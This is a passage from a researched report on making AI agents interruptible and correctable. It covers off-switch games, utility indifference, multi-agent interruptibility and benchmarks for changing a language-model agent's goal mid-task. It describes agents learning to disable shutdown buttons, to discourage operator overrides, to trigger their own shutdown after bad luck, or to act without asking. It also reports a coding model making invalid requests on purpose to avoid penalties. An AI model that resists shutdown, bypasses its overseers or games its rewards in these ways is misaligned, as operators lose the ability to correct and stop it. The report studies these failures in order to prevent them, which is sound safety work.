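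The evolution strategy varies whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. In all 100 training runs on the oversight test, it learned to pass the check and then cheat, which earns the highest reward. Q-learning earned less, but Langlois and Everitt consider it preferable because it cheats openly, which exposes the flaw in the reward.

The whisky column shows the drawback of a method that ignores changes to its actions. The method ignores them whether they come from an operator or from a fault, so a signal with a sticking relay would keep choosing plans that depend on that relay. Designers who can tell the two causes apart can avoid this by recording the intended action for faults and the executed action for overrides.

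Planned interruptions raise a similar problem. Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent expecting a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. A battery agent that acts as if nobody will ever disconnect it won't charge before scheduled maintenance.

### Two cars on a narrow road

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from a reward for speed and a penalty for following too closely. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast with a wide gap between them.

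Now suppose Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but never does so when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car can then go faster by following too closely. If driving fast earns 10 points per minute, driving slowly earns 4 and following too closely loses 2, then Bob's car earns 8 points per minute by staying close. Keeping the proper distance earns 10 when Adam doesn't brake and 4 when he does, so it earns less on average if he brakes more than a third of the time. When there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, he doesn't dare to because Bob's car is too close.

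Adam's controls work perfectly, and nobody ever interrupts Bob's car. Giving each car a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own would therefore not solve the problem. Bob's car would have no interruptions to ignore, and its learning procedure would treat Adam's braking as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could use the same effect to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. On a grid with many owners, one company might similarly train a competitor's agents by interrupting its own.

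### A definition for groups

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares the learned policy with the best one. In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and they are still learning too. Many multi-agent methods have no guarantee of settling on a best policy even without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask for something more modest, that interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged. A group has this property, dynamic safe interruptibility, if it meets two conditions for any initiation function and any interruption policy:

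1. Some schedule of θ rises to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given all the agents' current Q-values, the state s and the action a, the probability of each possible update is independent of θ. For agent i, P(Q′ᵢ | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a, θ) = P(Q′ᵢ | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a), where Q′ᵢ is its table of Q-values after the step and m is the number of agents.

The first condition can be met, but this can take an extremely long time. In the worst case, operators try to interrupt every agent at every step. If each agent obeys 90 per cent of the time and explores on a tenth of the remaining steps, it makes a free exploratory move on 1 step in 100. Ten agents all make such a move at the same time on 1 step in 10^20. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed their schedules for this worst case and expect faster ones to work in practice.

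The second condition keeps interruptions from distorting each update, but they can still affect the final result by leading the agents into some situations more often than others. For example, ten traffic signals might learn to time their greens for either eastbound or westbound traffic, and either pattern would be stable once established. Frequent interruptions in favour of eastbound traffic could determine which pattern they learn, even if no update were distorted.

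### Agents that see every action

Suppose every agent sees what all the others did at each step and keeps a Q-value for each joint action. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such a group meets both conditions if it explores enough and its learning rule is neutral. A rule is neutral if it doesn't use θ and θ affects the recorded experience only through the joint action. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't because it also records the next action, which may be forced.

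The proof relies on the fact that, once the traffic and all ten settings are fixed, the cars move in the same way whether an agent or an operator chose the settings. An agent that observes the joint action can therefore attribute a queue to signal 4's red light without information about who ordered it.

This requires far more memory. With four settings per signal, each agent has to store 4^10 values for every traffic situation instead of four. The agents also have to share all their actions, which separate owners may refuse to allow.

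Even an agent that knows the value of every joint action has to predict what the others will do before choosing its own action. If it bases this prediction on their past behaviour, the interruptions in that record again distort its learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that in such cases the second condition would have to cover everything the agent's choice depends on, not only its Q-values.

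### A matching game

Agents that see only their own actions fail the second condition even in a simple game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. They use Q-learning and, with probability ε, explore by picking 0 or 1 at random. At every step, an operator tries to make A play 0 and B play 1, and each agent obeys with probability θ.

Suppose B currently prefers 1 and A plays 0. A earns a point only if B ignores the interruption, explores and picks 0. This has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 at θ = 0.9. A's update for playing 0 therefore depends on how often B obeys its operator, which the second condition forbids.

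This is enough for the proof, but the distortion is harmless here, since A should play 1 in both cases. It does real damage if B prefers 0:

| A's action | Chance of a point, θ = 0 | Chance of a point, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

Without interruptions, both agents would settle on 0. With them, A learns to play 1 because the operator usually forces B to play 1, and B likewise learns to play 0 in response to A's interruptions. If the operator then stops interrupting and the agents stop exploring, A plays 1, B plays 0, and they never match.

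### Discarding interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent in the group was interrupted. If so, all of them discard that step. With a neutral rule and enough exploration, agents that see only their own actions then meet both conditions. In the two-car example, Bob's car would discard every step on which Adam took control, so the advantage of following closely would disappear from its data.

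The share of steps discarded grows quickly with the size of the group. If 20 agents are each interrupted 5 per cent of the time, independently, about 36 per cent of steps (0.95^20) have no interruption. The group discards the other 64 per cent and needs nearly three times as many steps to collect the same amount of data. With 60 agents, roughly the number of load points in the 2024 Virginia event, it would discard 95 per cent. If interruptions always hit all the agents together, the group would discard only 5 per cent of steps, whatever its size.

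The signal also has to reach all the agents. One bit per step is much less to share than every agent's action, but if a message is lost, a distorted step stays in the data.

Discarding too much data can introduce a new error. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The first is worth 1/2, and the second is worth 1/3 on average because some runs end at 2/3 and others do worse. If an operator interrupts all the worse runs and an engineer deletes them from the record, the second action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then prefers it, and the operator has to interrupt the agent more often.

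El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this error because they discard single steps, and in their model the decision to interrupt comes before the step's outcome. An engineer who also deleted the minute before each override would remove the evidence of why the override was needed.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, ran into a related problem with a model that it trains on real users' sessions. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the company at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on purpose because, as Daily Dose of DS's *RL Course Part 13* explains, this let it avoid negative rewards. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures. Designers can't treat interruptions the same way, because penalising them would teach the agent to avoid them. They have to make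 sure instead that an agent cannot gain by provoking an interruption when its work is going badly.

### Beyond lookup tables

The theorems about groups assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a way to reach every state from every other. They also assume that each agent observes the state of the whole system and stores its Q-values in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each case. The ten signals violate one of these assumptions because they observe only their own junctions. Using a neural network violates another, because an update for one situation also changes the network's estimates for similar ones.

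El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. They expect that a network might fit too closely to the situations that interruptions lead to, and suggest training more often on data from long after the last interruption. Later work with neural networks mostly concerns single agents, so the guarantee for groups still has no equivalent for agents that use them.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains a drone with overrides that start at random times and last for random periods. A mask excludes the overridden steps from policy updates, much as the discarding method does. The network's memory keeps updating during the override, so the drone doesn't resume with outdated information about its flight. An override can still affect learning if the estimated value of an earlier action includes rewards from the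 overridden period.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a virtual world, where it can continue its task while a person controls the real machine. The agent then doesn't experience the interruption as a loss. For a group of agents, the virtual world would also have to imitate the others, whose behaviour may be the hardest part to simulate.

Some robotics researchers instead want robots to learn to avoid interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene. This makes sense if people intervene only when the robot makes a mistake, because a better robot then needs less help. But a robot can also reduce interventions by making them difficult, as Bob's car did, and the negative reward doesn't distinguish between the two. *The Geometry of Learning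 to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which also aims to reduce interventions, tests its policies both with and without the expert who intervenes. The test without the expert is more informative, because a robot that has only learned to keep the expert away should do badly in it.

A good score on the off-switch grid can mislead when the agent is a language model. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the grid without explaining the goal or the rewards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had by far the best safety score, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the freezing square for an item to collect. It walked in, froze, and concluded it had picked the item up. They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not on this grid, so their results don't show whether such training teaches a language model to disable its off switch.

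### Agents that no longer learn

Many agents stop learning before deployment, so later interruptions can't distort their Q-values or network weights. Orseau and Armstrong note that a designer can train an agent to the best policy first and then add the interruption mechanism. Such an agent has nothing left to explore, so it can obey every interruption from the start.

Freezing a policy also preserves any distortion it acquired in training. Agents A and B in the matching game would keep mismatching for as long as they ran. A company that buys trained agents therefore needs to know how the developer handled interruptions during training, and should test the whole group with interruptions switched off.

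Retraining brings the problem back. If a city retrains its signals once a year on their operating records, they learn from a year of overrides at once. The records need to include the action each signal carried out and mark every step on which an operator overrode any signal. In a group with both fixed and learning agents, the learning agents can also adapt to overrides of the fixed ones, as Bob's car adapted to Adam's braking.

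A language-model agent can learn without any change to its weights if it keeps notes. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), models played short series of runs on the off-switch grid and revised a written set of rules after each series. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the detour over the button by default, and still did after reflecting on its rewards alone. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it wrote itself a rule against doing so and took the direct route in all three repetitions of the experiment. With Gemini 3 Flash, the warnings made no clear difference.

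The experiment shows that a fixed model can carry a lesson about its off switch from one run to the next through its notes. It doesn't show that Claude became indifferent to interruption in general, because the warning specified the exact action to avoid. Other notes could carry the opposite lesson. For example, an agent might record that operators tend to stop large jobs, and start splitting them into small ones. Operators can at least read and delete such notes, which is much easier than finding the same lesson in a network's weights.

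## When an agent has reason to accept an override

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from changing what an agent learns to prefer. But an agent that plans ahead can have a reason to resist an override even if it has never experienced one. If a shutdown would leave its standing objective unmet, preventing the shutdown serves that objective.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe the disposition that designers would want instead. A corrigible agent:

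- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault
- preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or creates new agents

A designer might try to get this behaviour by penalising the agent for blocking its button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to resist, so it would look for ways that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The problem arises only when an agent can consider disabling its button or talking people out of pressing it, so it doesn't affect a simple device such as a protective relay.

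### Making shutdown worth the same as work

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and pursue its normal goal otherwise. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

Suppose an agent that runs a grid battery expects to earn 100 points from a normal day's work and 1 point for shutting down when told to. An operator has a 20 per cent chance of pressing the shutdown button, and the agent would lose 5 points of work by disabling it. The agent expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2 points if it leaves the button alone and 95 if it disables it, so it disables it. If shutting down earned 200 points instead, the agent would do best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

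Utility indifference is an attempt to remove both incentives by making the two outcomes equally valuable. LessWrong's *utility indifference* traces the idea to a technical report by Stuart Armstrong. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives its shutdown utility U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Here U_N is the utility from normal work and E is the expected value. In the example, the correction is 100 − 1 = 99, so the agent expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent has no reason to disable the button, because doing so would leave it with only 95. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, and the agent can gain only by shutting down.

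Soares and colleagues show that this still fails in two ways. In one, the agent writes software for other machines, and making them respond to the shutdown button would lower its score for normal work by 1 point. The agent won't accept even that loss, because if someone later presses the button and the machines keep running, an equal rise in the correction cancels the fall in U_S. An indifferent agent could therefore shut down as ordered and leave behind machines that nobody can stop.

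The other failure is that the agent may trigger its own override after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it gets 5 points on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent like this running a battery on a grid might arrange its own shutdown whenever the day was going badly, which is when operators need the battery most.

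Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the correction might solve the coin problem, but they expect the problem with other machines to be harder. They also point out that someone has to define shutdown, because an agent running heavy machinery on a building site could endanger people nearby if it stopped everything at once.

### Deferring because the operator may know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a positive reason to keep its off switch. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

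Suppose the battery agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the agent would do better to switch itself off. Deferring to a faultless operator is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the operator would allow the action only when it was good.

Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e. The agent gets the +10 only when the operator correctly allows a good action, and the −20 when the operator wrongly allows a bad one. Deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This is better than switching off if e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

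In this example, an agent with a worse operator would switch itself off, which is at least safe. An agent that is more confident in its action would bypass the operator instead:

| What the agent believes about the action | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Deferring is best while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below 43% |
| +10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | e is below 18% |
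| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10e | never; equal to acting if e = 0 |

Whether the agent defers therefore depends partly on how well the operator understands the situation. If operators made approval decisions with the error rates from the drone-collective experiment, the agent in the second row would defer to an operator who saw only the collectives (10 per cent errors) and bypass one who saw every drone (35 per cent errors). Deferring to an overloaded operator who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting without one.

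The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the operator would allow the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time, and deferring in the first row would be worth about 3.4. Their example of a person to whom an agent should not defer is a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, because the car already has the information it needs to act correctly and the toddler is in no position to correct it.

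### What the argument for deferring assumes

The agent defers only because the person's decision is informative. If the off switch worked at random, deferring would never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might still not defer to a person, either because it does not value learning or because it doubts that the person's decision would reveal what people prefer.

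*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out a further condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A battery agent with its own line sensors, for example, would have less reason to wait for an operator who reads the same sensors. *The Veto Variable* also cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order.

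Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper objection that uncertainty makes an agent open to correction only about the things it is uncertain about. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The programmers defined the goal wrongly, and the agent was never uncertain about that definition.

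### Two agents that can both ask

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, extended the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take one of two ordinary actions, α or β, or ask the human to choose for it. The agents aren't sure how many points each combination of actions is worth.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible if it has a single equilibrium and both agents ask in it. They require a single equilibrium because the agents might otherwise settle on one in which neither asks.

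One of their examples could describe two industrial robots that have to divide two resources. In one possible game, the best result is for robot 1 to take α and robot 2 to take β, which earns both of them 4 points. In the other game, the best result is the reverse. Suppose the robots consider the two games equally likely. The human chooses the best available result with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Each robot then has the same expected points, shown here for robot 1:

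| Robot 1 | Robot 2 takes α | Robot 2 takes β | Robot 2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes α | 3 | 2.5 | 2 + 1.5p |
| Takes β | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 + 1.5p |
| Asks | 2 + 1.5p | 1.5 + 1.5p | 1 + 3p |

If p is above 2/3, each robot does best by asking, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to ask. They earn 4 points if the human never makes mistakes. If p is below 2/3, both take α and earn 3 on average, even though they want the same thing as the human.

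In the paper's second example, where the agents' interests may conflict, there are regions where one agent asks *more* often as the human becomes less rational. The example includes a game in which, whatever pair of ordinary actions the robots choose, one of them would rather switch. In that game on its own, for p between 1/2 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which robot 1 asks with probability p and robot 2 with probability 2 − 2p. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, robot 1 asks 60 per cent of the time instead of 75, but robot 2 asks 80 per cent of the time instead of 50.

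This happens because each robot's strategy has to leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. When the human becomes less reliable, asking becomes less attractive to robot 1. In this equilibrium, robot 1 does better by asking than by acting only when robot 2 asks too, so robot 2 has to ask more often to keep robot 1 indifferent between the two. An operator therefore could not assume that agents who ask often find the answers helpful. If overload made the operator less accurate, one agent might send more requests.

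This result depends on the model's questionable assumption that when both robots ask and the human chooses well, each robot gets its own best result of 4 points. No pair of actions in the conflict game gives both robots 4, so a real human would have to favour one of them. The model also lets the agents ask without penalty, however many requests the human already has.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied an agent that defends a computer network against an adversary. If the human is rational and on the defender's side, a defender that is somewhat uncertain about the payoffs will ask the human. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting. The researchers expect agents with more possible actions or more adversaries to ask less, because an imperfect human's answer then helps them less.

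### When the agent knows something the operator doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that even an agent with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person may do best by bypassing that person.

In the main example, an agent has code that would delete some files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

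| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. A person with version 1.0 refuses, because +3 and −5 average −1. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because −1 and +5 average +2. Over the four combinations, the average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent and the person do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they refuse if they have version 1.0 and agree if they have version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is their best pair of strategies, but under it the agent sometimes runs code that a fully informed person would have stopped.

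Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. If the person has only some of the agent's relevant information, giving them more can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best strategy is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding one possible message to a limited communication channel changes the agent from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

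However, if the agent can report everything it observes, there is always a best strategy in which it defers. In the file example, it would only have to name the type of code. The person would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But an agent on a real grid observes far more than one fact, and an operator who is already short of time may not read a full report.

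Even a short request helps only if the operator interprets it correctly. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a high shelf at speed. Doing so is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is damaged. The operator, who can't see the bracket, puts the chance of damage at 30 per cent. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator would let the robot go ahead.

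The robot's sensors show that the bracket is damaged. But asking the operator carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects the operator to approve anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understood a request to mean "I have found a hazard", the robot would ask, the operator would stop it, and the only loss would be that penalty. This is an argument against making agents ask for routine confirmation, because a request that comes every time can't serve as a warning.

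### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds to these results by making deference valuable in itself. The agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. wait for the person's approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions with large or irreversible effects
5. do the task

The ranking is meant to work like a lexicographic order, but Nayebi implements it as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. This works because every objective has a limited range. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 2. Suppose truthfulness, low impact and the task have weights of 40, 30 and 1, and their scores can vary by at most 2, 1 and 20. The most the agent could gain on these three by not waiting is 2 × 40 + 1 × 30 + 20 × 1 = 130. If the weight on waiting is above 65,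 the agent would lose more than 130 by not waiting, so it always waits.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, such an agent waits whenever it can, whatever it and the operator each know and however often the operator makes mistakes. It no longer needs a reason to think the operator knows better. If the operator also shuts it down whenever the task looks harmful, and shutdown itself does no harm on average, people are no worse off on average for using the agent.

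The drawback is that a person has to approve every action. Ten traffic signals that each requested approval every five seconds would send 120 requests a minute, three times as many as the 20 staff in the earlier Waymo illustration could answer. A designer could reduce the number of requests by defining an action broadly, so that the operator approves a timing plan for the whole morning instead of each green light. But the operator would then have no say in the individual choices.

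Nayebi extends the proof to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, which inherit the same five objectives. This addresses the problem that utility indifference failed to solve, but the conditions are very restrictive. The safety margin for the fourth objective can't exceed that objective's weight, yet it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Because the other three of those weights are larger than the fourth, both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The agent would then value a reward on the next step at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which rules out most planning. The bound on the chance of failure also loosens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1, it is about a billion times weaker for ten rounds than for one.

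Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever behave incorrigibly. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, and this is known to be impossible in general. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. The remaining difficulty is that the agent needs reliable scores for qualities such as truthfulness. Nayebi considers current measures workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but not yet for agents that use tools for hours.

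### Learning when to ask

An agent would need far less of an operator's time if it asked only when the risk justified it. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati add a control layer to an already trained agent. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
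|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. First, any change in the agent's own strategy must change its total reward by exactly as much as it changes a quantity that forms part of the human's total. Second, the rest of the human's total must not fall when the agent asks less. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the result is almost true by definition. If each also has a private reward of up to κ per step, the human's loss can be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ when γ is 0.99.

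The researchers tested the idea in a grid world, where they placed lava across an efficient route the agent had already learned. The shared reward was −50 for entering lava, −0.1 for asking and −0.1 for overseeing. Asking and overseeing together reduce the reward by 0.2, so a check that keeps the agent out of lava raises the expected reward when the risk of entering it is above 0.2/50, or one in 250. The simulated human didn't know the way to the goal and picked a random safe move.

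Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50 to 28 per cent, as the two learned to intervene only near the lava. In a further test with 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, two language models, one playing the human, also learned to coordinate their checks. This shows that the two roles can adapt to each other in training, but it does not show that a human operator would keep up.

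The table also shows that the human cannot stop an agent that chooses to play, which is the main weakness for infrastructure. Overman and Bayati chose this design to study what makes an agent ask when nobody can force it to. A real system would need a separate stop that works without the agent's cooperation. The designer also has to list the unsafe actions in advance, and before July 2024 such a list would probably have left out the data centres' response to a third voltage dip.

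### Shutdown in which circumstances?

These models mostly treat shutdown as something an agent should always accept. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this is too broad and that the problem should be tied to specified circumstances. In Thorstad's version, an agent in those circumstances should shut down when someone requests it and should not try to prevent such requests. It should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The request can take any form, not just a button press. Thorstad also drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

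Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people would be unable to shut it down. For that argument, C means situations in which the agent's actions would lead to such a catastrophe. In tests, some AI models have sometimes failed to comply with shutdown, but Thorstad considers this weak evidence about what they would do in those situations.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when its owner tells it to. The request also gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, much as in the off-switch game.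 This reply assumes that the agent cares about what people want or takes their warnings seriously, which is what designers of corrigible agents are trying to ensure.

The choice of circumstances matters because a general solution may make agents less useful. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Such an agent would do its work well for however long it ran, but would not give anything up to run longer. Thorstad objects that running longer is often worthwhile. Suppose an agent could collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. Researchers have trained agents of this kind to choose between the two lengths at random, so this agent would collect about 50 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100.

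For infrastructure, C would cover much more than existential catastrophe, and it would differ between agents. A traffic signal can accept a stop at almost any time if it has a safe setting to fall back on, while a driverless car on a railway crossing should clear the tracks first. But an agent that obeys only in certain circumstances must be able to recognise them, and Waymo's cars did not always recognise a closed lane. Making obedience the default and listing the few exceptions is probably safer, because an agent that fails to recognise its situation will then stop when told to.

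## Changing the goal of a running language-model agent

An agent that has no reason to resist an override can still carry it out badly. When a user gives a language-model agent a new goal partway through a task, the agent has to adopt that goal, deal with what it has already done for the old one, and stop any work still in progress. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

### Does the new instruction take hold?

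Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested the first step with a benchmark called InterruptBench. It has 165 web tasks on a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, a map, a shop and a system for managing a shop's content. The researchers split each request into an opening instruction and a later message, in three ways:

- With an addition, the user leaves out a detail and supplies it later.
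- With a revision, the user makes a mistake and corrects it.
- With a retraction, the user sets an unnecessary condition and withdraws it.

To time the interruption, they first let the agent complete the opening instruction. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of its actions, inserted the new message and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth, with the website in the state those six actions had left it.

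After an added message, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks and Mistral Large 3 about 23 per cent. Without the message, they would have completed 13 and 8 per cent. The other four models scored between 26 and 44 per cent with the message. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. Newer models have replaced all six, so these scores are weak evidence of how often today's agents fail.

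The scores also don't show whether an agent failed because it mishandled the change or because the task was too hard for it anyway, since the comparison runs never received the update. Comparing against runs that had the complete request from the start would separate the two.

In one task, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had asked the map site for a route, the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site calculate the route again before answering.

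An agent that runs grid studies could make the same mistake. If an engineer tells it to simulate the loss of line 12 instead of line 7, but line 7 is still switched off in the simulator, the report could contain the wrong numbers under the correct title. An operator would have to check the simulator's settings, because the agent's acknowledgement of the new instruction would not reveal the error.

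Increased activity after the message isn't good evidence of adaptation either. On tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the message, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average when it received the message. Opus wrote about 350 more on the tasks it failed both ways.

Zou and colleagues also tried up to three updates in a row. Opus completed 5 per cent of these tasks with no update, 21 per cent with one, 36 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three. This increase is expected because each update supplied information that the task required. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2 to 20.6 per cent at the third update. The researchers interpret this drop as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but it amounts to one task out of 165.

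These updates were designed to leave the agent's existing progress valid. Real changes of goal often invalidate such progress, and the agent then has to deal with its past actions.

### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide what an agent would have to undo into two parts. One is its context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, as AGDebugger does when it resets a conversation. The other is the outside world, where the cost of going back depends on the action. They sort actions into four classes:

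- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or searching a database, leave the world as it was. (In computing, the word usually has the broader meaning that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a draft can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can correct an email it has sent, or cancel a booking for a fee.
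- Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of a file.

If an idempotent action conflicts with the new goal, the agent has nothing to undo. Undoing a reversible action takes as much work as performing its inverse, which is usually little. A compensable action always takes some work to make up for, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to meet the new goal in full. It follows from these definitions that once the agent has acted, a better model can't reduce the work required, though better tools could have made the action easier to undo. For example, a mail program that holds each message for ten minutes makes sending an email reversible for that long.

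Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of n actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost. This is doubtful because ρ doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. Suppose an agent has three tools for looking things up and one for making payments, so ρ is 0.75. The formula predicts an average of at least ten actions with an unavoidable cost in a run of 40, but the agent may look things up 39 times and pay once. Even that payment adds no such cost if it still suits the new goal.

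The classes are also harder to assign on physical equipment. If an agent opens a switch and cuts off a hospital for ten minutes, an operator can reverse the action by closing the switch, but that doesn't undo the outage. An engineer would have to classify both the movement of the switch and its effect on customers, which can change from one hour to the next.

### Going back to the first conflict

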